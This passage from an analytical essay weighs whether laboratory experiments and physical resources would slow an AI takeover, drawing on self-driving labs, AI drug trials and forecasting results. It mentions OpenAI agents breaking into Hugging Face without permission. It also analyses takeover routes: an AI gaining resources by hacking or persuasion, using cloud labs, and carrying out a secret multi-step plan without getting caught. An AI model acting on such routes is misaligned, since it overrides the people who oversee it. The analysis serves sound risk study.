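Amodei has since become more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would let them accept AI predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of some slow tests. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". At that pace, a drug entering the pipeline now would come out in 2033 or 2034, so his forecast leaves time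 for about one trip through the pipeline. He is therefore counting on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

Drug approval times are a misleading guide to how quickly an AI could take over. Trials are slow largely because regulators want to protect patients from drugs that are dangerous or barely work. Approval can be much quicker when a product works very well, and Amodei notes that the first mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months. He also points out that only a well-behaved AI would accept legal and ethical limits. A system trying to seize power wouldn't need a licence or proof of safety, but it would still need its inventions to work, and each failure would mean another round of testing.

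### Protein folding and the drugs that followed

Protein folding, one of the problems solved in the scenario Kelly quoted, has been partly solved. In late 2020 AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. A computer can now predict in minutes or hours a shape that might once have taken a laboratory months to determine. AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry.

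The way AlphaFold predicts protein folding partly supports Kelly. Researchers had spent decades trying to predict folding from carefully designed physical models, which is about as close to pure thought as biology gets, and Amodei says AlphaFold was much more effective. AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It saved calendar time by making many later experiments unnecessary, but a machine without those measurements couldn't have done this in the same way.

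AlphaFold did not lead to self-assembling machines within two days. That is weak evidence about superintelligence, since AlphaFold does a single task and could not place an order. But we did learn that protein structure was only one of many obstacles in medicine. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that will stick to it, but they still have to find out whether the molecule helps patients, what else it does in the body, and what dose is safe.

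Of the drugs designed with AI, rentosertib has got furthest in answering those questions, according to Shimabukuro (2026), who calls its trial the most important clinical milestone so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, as a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In 2025 Nature Medicine published a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, a period that a more capable designer could not have shortened. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, and those on the placebo lost a little. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and larger ones would have to confirm them.

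*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues, counted how many such drugs had passed each phase. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40 per cent passed the second, which tests whether a drug works, close to the usual rate. The numbers were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had become good at designing well-behaved molecules while knowledge of which proteins matter in a disease remained poor. Kelly said nobody could get that second kind of knowledge by thinking.

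The writer Sarah Constantin offered a bet on the same point in 2024. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdrew much of her earlier skepticism about AI but still held that no version of AlphaFold would replace *in vitro* experiments, which test cells or molecules outside a living body. Specifically, she didn't believe any drug would enter clinical trials without an *in vitro* test before the animal tests. She reasoned that papers, manuals and diagrams don't contain enough of the relevant information for an AI to invent things that work the first time.

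The bet is admirably clear, since one drug could lose it for her, but winning it would prove less. Tests on cells are cheap and quick compared with a clinical trial, so a sensible company would run them even if its AI were right 95 per cent of the time. She could therefore go on winning for decades even if the slow parts of drug development became much shorter.

### Work at the laboratory bench

Experiments require practical skill as well as time. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether advice from AI could make up for a lack of tacit knowledge. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI chatbots for a set of tasks that together modelled a complex virology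 procedure.

The chatbots made no clear difference to the main result. Of the people who had them, 5.2 per cent completed the core procedure, against 6.6 per cent of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For instance, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

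The headline percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a huge effect on finishing the whole procedure. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. It is still good evidence that models with high scores on written biology tests didn't turn beginners into competent experimenters. The trial didn't test whether an AI could direct experts or robots.

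In spring 2026 Anthropic formed a biology research group with its own laboratory. On 23 September it announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its AI had made a discovery there "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Some 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern that resembled CRISPR beside the gene for an odd-looking version of the enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria.

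Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had just finished his doctorate in Copenhagen, told reporters that this was "essentially the same finding" as one in his unpublished research. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and had given Claude drafts of his thesis and of a paper about them. He suspects Anthropic's system drew on this material. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the enzyme system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them. Nobody outside the company can yet determine whether its system used his drafts.

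If Mestre is right, the case provides little evidence of what AI can discover unaided. If Anthropic is right, it is a modest example of what Yudkowsky had in mind, because some of the evidence was already in the data from a 2022 experiment. Either way, the search was the quick part. Anthropic says that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But no peer-reviewed journal has published the work, and the company still doesn't know what the enzymes do. Finding out requires experiments, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human scientists perform all of its laboratory work. Even a search a hundred times faster would not shorten those experiments.

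### Mathematics, where thinking is nearly the whole job

If experiments are what hold AI back in biology, it should advance much faster in mathematics, where proofs don't need experiments. In Amdahl's formula, *p* is close to 1 for mathematics. If thinking took up 95 per cent of mathematicians' time and became extremely fast, they could work up to 20 times faster, compared with 1.25 times in the ten-year programme above.

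In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They include a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. No laboratory has announced a comparable number of biological discoveries at once.

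Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine these claims. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, though people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the paper claims to prove. The rest have no Lean proof, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

The contrast fits Kelly's argument well but doesn't prove it, because checkable answers also make models easier to train on mathematics. AI would therefore be further along in mathematics than in biology even if biological experiments were instantaneous. In both subjects, the slow part that remains is checking the machine's answers. Software can do much of that in mathematics, but a biologist who wants to know what an enzyme does in a living cell has to run an experiment or trust a simulation that somebody has already tested against real cells.

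## Automated laboratories as a test

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Such laboratories are a partial test of Kelly's argument because they automate much of the human work in an experiment without changing the physical process. Research should go much faster in them if people cause most of the delay, but not if the delay comes from cells that take days to grow.

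### How the loop works

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of the field, describes the basic cycle. In practice it looks something like this:

1. The software builds a model of what the laboratory knows so far, such as how well each possible recipe is likely to work.
2. It selects the next experiment, or a batch of them.
3. It translates the selection into exact commands for the machines.
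4. Robots prepare and run the experiment.
5. Instruments measure the results, and the software analyses them.
6. The software updates its model and starts again.

To select experiments, many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. For every recipe it could try, the software keeps a prediction and an estimate of how wrong that prediction might be. Always testing the recipe with the best prediction would be a mistake, because the laboratory would keep trying small variations on what it already knew. A simple version of the method therefore gives extra credit for uncertainty:

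score = predicted result + *k* × uncertainty

Here the number *k* sets how strongly the search favors recipes with uncertain yields. Suppose recipe A should yield 10 grams, give or take 1, and recipe B should yield 8, give or take 4. If *k* is 1, A scores 11 and B scores 12, so the laboratory tests B. If B yields only 5 grams, the software lowers its predictions for similar recipes and probably tries A next. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a fuller formula, which also subtracts points for cost and risk.

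Bayesian optimisation is an efficient way to search a list of options, but somebody has to write the list, and the method can't select an ingredient that isn't on it.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) defines a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that customers run remotely through software, with robots doing the experiments and returning the data. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* distinguishes cloud laboratories, which carry out a human operator's instructions, from a "robot scientist", which also comes up with the hypotheses and designs the experiments. The two are often combined. An AI with an account at a cloud laboratory could devise experiments itself and have the laboratory carry them out. This would be more convenient than using the laboratories in Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, which take orders by courier.

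### Adam, Eve and the difference between throughput and latency

The first robot scientist, Adam, began work at Aberystwyth University in Wales at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it searched for the genes that encode certain enzymes in baker's yeast. Biologists knew that the yeast contained these enzymes but had not identified the genes. Adam's software found the genes for the same enzymes in other organisms, looked for similar genes in yeast, and worked out which nutrients should change the growth of a strain that lacked a candidate gene. Its robots then grew the strains to test these predictions.

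Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers checked three of the 12 by hand and found evidence for six more in published papers, so some of the knowledge could already have been pieced together from the literature. Adam also reached one conclusion that was probably wrong, because its model of yeast left out a kind of regulation that could have produced the same result.

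Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical experiment ran for four days. The first figure is its throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory gets through in a given time. The second is its latency, the time it takes to get one answer. A simple rule from the study of queues connects them when a laboratory is running steadily:

experiments in progress = throughput × latency

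Adding machines lets an automated laboratory run more experiments at once, but doesn't make each one finish sooner. At full capacity, Adam would have had 4,000 experiments in progress at once. With twice as many robots and incubators, it could have started 2,000 a day, but each would still have taken four days to produce an answer.

Adam's successor, Eve, looked for drugs. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, report that Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. It could also learn from its early results and choose the next 64 compounds to test, using a rule much like the one above. Its best-known finding was that TNP-470, previously investigated as a cancer drug, strongly blocks an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. But that finding came from conventional screening, in which Eve tested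 every compound in a collection of about 1,600 approved drugs. Other researchers had already shown that TNP-470 slowed the growth of a related parasite.

With Eve, the bottleneck moved from screening compounds to the work before and after it. Eve could screen 10,000 compounds a day, enough to get through its larger collection of 14,400 in about a day and a half. But someone first had to engineer yeast strains that would show whether a compound worked, which took one person about a month for each enzyme, though Williams and colleagues considered this much faster than the usual methods. Eve also could not make new compounds or carry out the years of testing that follow a promising result.

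A robot at the University of Liverpool did very well at a narrower task. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm on a wheeled base that moved around an ordinary laboratory and used the same instruments as the human chemists. People had chosen its goal, which was to find mixtures that produce hydrogen from water when light shines on them, and the ten variables it could adjust. In eight days it ran 688 experiments, using Bayesian optimisation to adjust the variables, and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it had started with.

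### A-Lab and the materials that weren't new

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders, a class of material used in batteries and ceramics. Before the first results came out, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) advertised that the lab could process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that made A-Lab famous. The experiment began with a list of compounds that computer calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on more than 24,000 publications suggested up to five recipes for each compound. Robots mixed the ingredients, baked them and ground up the product. An instrument then fired X-rays at the powder, and other software compared the scattering pattern with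 those expected from known and predicted crystals. If less than half the powder was the target compound, the software used information from the failed reaction to propose another recipe.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about one every 70 minutes, though each recipe took much longer. Each sample warmed slowly to 300°C for over two hours, heated further, stayed at its top temperature for four hours, and then cooled naturally. A-Lab could work at this rate because it had four furnaces that each held eight samples.

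Slow reactions were the problem for 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab clearly failed to make, and some compounds needed more time in the furnace than they got. Two more targets formed when the researchers reground some of the failed samples by hand and baked them at higher temperatures. The wait was therefore a physical requirement, and a smarter planner might well have chosen to wait longer.

The original paper claimed that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel materials it attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the claimed successes, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of the products.

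Leeman and colleagues' most interesting objection was that the calculations assumed each element in a crystal occupies its own positions. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, which is called disorder. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the team judged that about two thirds of the supposed discoveries were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The team was still impressed that robots could carry out the whole process.

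Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, had replied to an earlier version of this criticism in December 2023. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement on these samples". He said his aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

In 2026 Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues that removes one compound from the reported successes because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. Of the other 40, their re-analysis confirmed 36 and found the X-ray evidence for four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel", which no longer appears in the paper's title, had meant new to the prediction software and not necessarily new to science.

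The correction doesn't fully settle the dispute, because the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. A-Lab could have made what the researchers asked for and still, as Leeman and colleagues argue, have made nothing new. For the question of pace, the most revealing fact is that the robots finished in 17 days, while the chemists took more than two years to agree on a public correction.

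Better AI could shorten that kind of delay, because much of the argument was about how to interpret data that A-Lab had already collected. But the four inconclusive compounds have X-ray patterns too similar to those of other materials. More analysis of the same patterns might not tell them apart, and somebody would have to measure the samples in another way.

A-Lab has kept running. *The Precursor Genome* presents 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients that the lab carried out autonomously, with full records of temperatures and weights. This is less exciting than 41 new materials, but it makes better use of a robot's ability to run continuously.

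### Language models in charge of the experiments

In December 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to operate chemistry equipment. Given a request in ordinary English, it searched the web, read the machines' manuals, wrote the code to control them and successfully ran two well-known types of reaction. A person still had to move plates between machines. Coscientist showed that a general-purpose language model could do planning that had previously needed software written for one laboratory, though it did not discover any new chemistry.

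OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger experiment, published in February 2026. They connected GPT-5, a model from August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. Its task was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the liquid contents of broken-open cells). Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures each, robots made and measured the mixtures, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

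After six rounds in six months and more than 36,000 mixtures, the best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the best published figure of $698. Each litre of mixture also produced 27 per cent more protein. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design errors, although software had rejected many faulty designs before they reached the robots.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The $698 figure comes from another group's paper. Smith and colleagues did not report making that group's recipe in their own laboratory with their own lysate, which would have been a fairer comparison. Halfway through, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA. At the same time, the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for analysing data, and the paper reporting the record it was trying to beat. Performance then jumped, and nobody can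 tell which change was responsible.

Multiplying the published cost per gram by the grams per litre gives a rough cost for a litre of mixture, which fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. The chemicals that GPT-5 was adjusting account for only about a sixth of that fall. Nearly all the rest came from using less lysate and less DNA, which the robots normally added in fixed amounts. GPT-5 still deserves credit for recipes that worked well with less of the expensive ingredients. It had also suggested several useful chemicals before it saw the rival paper that relied on them.

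The researchers also tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, with mixed results. A standard laboratory test detected six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the improvement for only one protein and one system. The work is best understood as a successful optimisation of a known process.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts on the physical world, draws the same distinction between optimisation in a "predefined world" and open-ended discovery. GPT-5 went partly beyond its predefined world by proposing more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its list, but people had to find and buy them. Most of the enzymes it proposed were not for sale, so it never tested them.

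The most impressive saving of time comes from a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into useful chemicals. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), an overview of automated chemistry, reports that Sargent and colleagues took five weeks to find a record-breaking catalyst for making propylene, a raw material for plastics. They estimated that conventional work would have taken 60 weeks. Their equipment could test 30 catalysts in two hours, but the overview gives much of the credit to software that let human experts inspect and edit what it had learned. Nobody ran the conventional search for comparison, but an estimated twelvefold saving on a whole project is still better evidence against Kelly than any number of samples per day, because it measures how long people waited for an answer they wanted.

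### Where the time goes

An experimental cycle consists of planning, handling samples, waiting for the physical process, measuring the result and interpreting it. A-Lab and the Ginkgo laboratory published enough detail to compare them.

| Part of the cycle | A-Lab | OpenAI and Ginkgo | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Software picks a recipe | GPT-5 designs the plates, but people buy new ingredients and fix problems between rounds | Large, until a person has to act |
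| Handling | 9 minutes to mix the powders, and robots move the samples | Robots fill hundreds of tiny wells on each plate | Large |
| Waiting | More than 6 hours of heating, then cooling | Usually 20 hours of incubation | Little or none |
| Measurement | 8 minutes per sample | Machines read each plate automatically | Large for many samples, small for one |
| Interpretation | Software decides at once, but experts disputed the results for years | GPT-5 analyses the data, and people check its conclusions | Large, if the software is right |

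Automation helped most with the steps that a person would otherwise do at a bench or a computer. Waiting times stayed roughly the same, and at Ginkgo they sometimes got longer. When the cloud laboratory was busy, plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the machines weren't free to take them out.

But waiting for the biology was a small part of the project. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, and the project took six months. Even the last three rounds, which went faster, took two months. The rest of the time went to other work, including running hundreds of plates through shared machines, correcting chemical stocks that clogged or separated, ordering ingredients and preparing better lysate. The published account doesn't divide the time between these jobs.

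### The people around the robots

All these laboratories depend on people to keep them running. Adam needed someone to supply yeast strains and other materials and to remove the waste. At A-Lab, people load the powders and containers, clean the sample holders when the clean ones run out, and deal with hardware faults. Szymanski and colleagues put the average rate of such faults at about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half. If each step of a 20-step process had an independent 3.9 per cent chance of a fault, the process would finish without a fault less than half the time.

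Robots are also bad at noticing errors. *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a camera system meant to help, and notes that in most self-driving laboratories the robots handle objects without detecting or correcting errors as they happen. A robot that misses a tube may carry on with the rest of the procedure. Handing control to language models makes mistakes more serious. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. More capable general-purpose robots could eventually take over some of the loading, cleaning and repair.

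At Ginkgo, people prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and wrote all the procedures the robots followed. GPT-5 could choose what went into the wells, but it could not have the robots run a new kind of experiment. The researchers restricted it so that it wouldn't waste time debugging robot code, and a newer model might do better with more freedom.

Having to write a new procedure for each kind of experiment may help explain why cloud laboratories have struggled as businesses. Transcriptic, one of the first, opened in 2012 and became part of a company called Strateos in 2019. Strateos later shifted from renting out its own robots towards selling control software to companies with their own laboratories. Ginkgo was worth about $15 billion when it went public in 2021, and its shares have since lost more than 90 per cent of their value. This is weak evidence about demand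 for remote experiments, because Ginkgo's main business then was engineering microbes for other companies. Researchers are still building shared facilities. *The convergent laboratory* describes one at Carnegie Mellon with more than 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet of robotic laboratory space.

Cloud laboratories can be useful to an AI even if they disappoint as businesses. Customers may prefer their own laboratories for reasons unrelated to the robots' speed, such as cost, habit or secrecy. The laboratories' dependence on staff matters more to the argument about takeover than their commercial performance. An AI running dangerous experiments in a cloud laboratory would need the people there to stock the ingredients and write the procedures, and some of them might ask what the work was for.

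### How much of Kelly's argument is left

As Kelly would have expected, none of these laboratories made yeast grow faster than usual. But the biology took about five days of the six-month Ginkgo project, whereas Kelly wrote as though it set the pace of research. If an AI could have removed every other delay, the same six rounds would have finished about 36 times faster. That is an upper limit, because the machines also need time to process the plates, but research could still speed up a great deal without any change to the biology.

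These results can't be extended to science in general, because researchers chose these problems partly for their speed. Sparkes and colleagues explain that yeast suits automated experiments because it is small and reproduces quickly. In a study of ageing in mice, most of the time is spent waiting for the mice to age. If the preparation takes a month and the mice take two years, perfectly automating the preparation would save about 4 per cent of the time. The claim that experiments set the pace looks wrong for many experiments that take hours or days, but these laboratories have barely tested it for those that take months or years.

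*Think Twice* suggests that software could reduce the number of experiments, and there is some evidence for this. By tracking which ingredients had already reacted to form which products, A-Lab could rule out up to 80 per cent of the possible recipes for some targets without trying them. But its software was built for one kind of chemistry, and the result doesn't show how much more a smarter system would save. To find out, researchers could give a weaker and a stronger model the same laboratory and the same unsolved problem, and count how many rounds of experiments each one needs. OpenAI and Ginkgo have the equipment to do this, but their study used only GPT-5.

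## Whether more intelligence brings more power

A stronger model that needed only half as many rounds of experiment as a weaker one, in the same laboratory, would show high returns to intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected high returns in almost everything, including strategy and persuasion, because the superintelligence they described starts with little except its mind.

### Davis's elephant

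Ernest Davis disputed that more intelligence brings more power in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book. He called its opening chapters the best survey of the subject he had seen, but he thought the chapters on danger rested on bad assumptions.

Davis questioned Bostrom's assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise almost without limit. He agreed that processing speed and memory are like that. But nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across species, and differences in brain size or speed don't seem to explain much about why some people are cleverer than others. Davis expected Bostrom to defend the assumption as a simplification, but objected that the case for a fast takeoff is much weaker without it.

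Davis also denied that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over the world. Davis replied that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to relate to us as we relate to a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

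An elephant has about 267 billion neurons and a house mouse about 71 million, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern. Elephants don't control mice, despite having nearly 3,800 times as many neurons. Humans have a third as many neurons as elephants but could wipe elephants out, though Gwern notes that an elephant's huge body takes up much of its brain's capacity. So most increases in brain size brought little control over other species, and one brought a great deal. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold, such as language, that let each generation build on what the last one knew, but that doesn't tell us whether there is another threshold above us.

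The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions, but said Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom had written that his equations were only illustrative, and he never said that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent. Humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite being far from omnipotent.

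MIRI's correction was right, but it leaves Davis's main question open, because an AI would still need a very large advantage over billions of people who have their own weapons, factories and computers. MIRI also said that Bostrom cared about intelligence as the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future. Under that definition, intelligence trivially brings power, but it is still uncertain whether machines that get better at mathematics and programming also get better at shaping the future.

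The disagreement was sharpest over speed. Davis wrote that "all that running faster does is to save you time", since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if given long enough. MIRI answered that saving time was the ability Bostrom was worried about, since he agreed with Yudkowsky that a machine could think a million times faster than people. In a note, MIRI conceded that if a breakthrough needed a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it might limit the AI more than its thinking speed did, and the AI would then be easier to monitor. Much depends on how many routes to power require physical resources that are similarly hard to get.

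### Three reasons returns might diminish

Some tasks have a ceiling on performance. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes can't lose, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old. Useful tasks can have ceilings too. Gwern cites a route through 1,904,711 cities that was already within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible by 2007. He uses it to show that a problem can be hopelessly hard to solve perfectly but easy to solve well, which is a good answer to the claim that such problems will stop AI. But it also means that no machine could shorten that route by more than about 0.05 per cent.

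Other events can't be predicted far ahead. In a chaotic system, small errors in measurement grow exponentially:

error after *t* days = initial error × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *d* is the number of days an error takes to double. If *d* is 2, halving the initial error adds two days of useful forecasts, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20. Thinking harder may not reduce the initial error, because that error depends on the instruments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) points out that weather forecasts become random about 15 days out.

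Chaos would limit an AI's long-range plans, but also those of its opponents. People also manage many things they can't predict. A pilot can't forecast each gust but can land the plane by correcting for gusts as they come. A machine that reacts faster than people could have an advantage even where it can't predict any further ahead.

The third reason is that thinking may need complementary inputs, such as laboratories, money, electricity or people willing to follow instructions. Suppose a project's output depends on cognition, *C*, and physical resources, *P*. If each is a poor substitute for the other, the relation might be:

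output = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*P*)

If they substitute well, it might instead be:

output = (½√*C* + ½√*P*)²

Both formulas give an output of 1 when *C* and *P* are both 1, but they diverge quickly as *C* rises.

| Cognition *C* | Physical resources *P* | Output if they substitute poorly | Output if they substitute well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |
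| 1,000 | 10 | 19.8 | 302 |

With the first formula, a thousandfold increase in cognition only about doubles output, and no further increase could push output past 2. This is Amdahl's law again, for a job that is half thinking. With the second, output rises 266-fold. The numbers are invented, but Davis and MIRI were in effect disagreeing about which formula is closer to the truth. The answer probably varies by task, since mathematics looks more like the second case and clinical trials more like the first.

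The last row matters most for takeover. Returns to intelligence are defined with other resources held fixed, but a real AI could try to get more of them. In the first case, an AI with plenty of cognition could increase its output nearly tenfold by acquiring ten times the physical resources. Its power would then depend on how well it could use its intelligence to gain resources, for example by earning money, breaking into computers or persuading people to help.

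### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish capability from power in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They define capability as how well a system performs tasks, and power as its ability to change the world around it. They think the word "intelligence" conflates the two.

They draw two arguments from the distinction. First, human power comes mostly from technology. Our brains are much like those of people who lived tens of thousands of years ago, but we can do vastly more. An AI should therefore be compared with people who have good tools, including other AI systems, rather than with an unaided person. Second, people decide how much power to give a system, so they can build very capable AI and still restrict what it can access. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" didn't mean mundane. They had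 compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal.

The first argument corrects Yudkowsky's comparisons with mice and chimpanzees, which, unlike people, have no machines to help them. But the argument is weaker if the tools people depend on might themselves be the problem.

The second argument holds only while people control access. Capability is different from power, but an AI can use some capabilities to gain power. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, got into systems without permission. Companies also have a commercial reason to grant access, because an assistant is more useful if it can spend money and change files.

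Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions, which few of the critics of 2014 had done. They thought that in some important areas most of the remaining error was unavoidable and people were already close to the limit. One was forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple tools. The other was persuading people to act against their own interests, where they predicted the same.

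### How small advantages add up

Gwern argued that even if people are close to the limit, a slightly better machine might still win. This was a reply to critics, including Ramez Naam, who argued from the mathematics of how fast problems get harder as they grow. If difficulty rises steeply, a far better machine can solve only slightly larger problems. The critics concluded that such a machine would earn only slightly larger rewards and make little difference to the world.

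Gwern disputes every step, and his reply to the last two is the most important here. In a competition, slightly better performance can take the whole prize, as when a runner wins by a hundredth of a second. He adds that advantages build up over repeated contests. His example is chess. In 2016 the best program had a rating of 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that is its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. (The formula counts a draw as half a win, so this is a simplification.)

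Much smaller edges add up too, over enough games. A player with a 55 per cent chance of winning each game wins a five-game match 59 per cent of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

This argument works when a player can lose some games and still win overall. A takeover might not allow any losses. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 94 per cent chance of success, and a single failure gets the AI caught and shut down. The whole plan then succeeds only 29 per cent of the time, although the AI is as good at each step as the program was at each game of chess. Gwern's argument therefore applies best to an AI that competes openly for years, say as an investor or an arms designer. It is weaker for an AI that has to carry out a long secret plan, unless it can recover from its mistakes or try again.

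### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to look for a ceiling on performance near human level, because some of the future is unpredictable and the best human forecasters have had years of practice. The forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, which asks hundreds of entrants for probabilities on questions such as whether an American state would restrict data centres. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans third and fourth.

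The margins at the top weren't enormous. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the standings on 20 August, about two weeks before the end. The leading bot had 660.6 points, about 6 per cent more than the best human's 620.6. The next human had 587.6, ahead of two more bots on 556.7 and 533.0.

A cup like this is weak evidence that AI has overtaken the best humans, since anyone can enter and the best forecasters in the world may not bother. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. Metaculus also runs a tournament that pits bots directly against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the average gap per question between the professionals and a team of the ten best bots, where zero means that the two teams did equally well:

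| Season | Professionals' lead over the bots |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The last two leads are far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about superforecasters, people with exceptional records at this kind of prediction. But the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It says it hasn't found language models to be as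 good as superforecasters in its work for clients, but admits that its sample is small.

On this evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, since the bots have matched trained people without clearly passing them. But even if there were no limit at that level, the bots would have to match people before passing them, and two seasons of near-equal results can't show whether they have stopped there. De Neufville thinks they can still improve, partly because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages.

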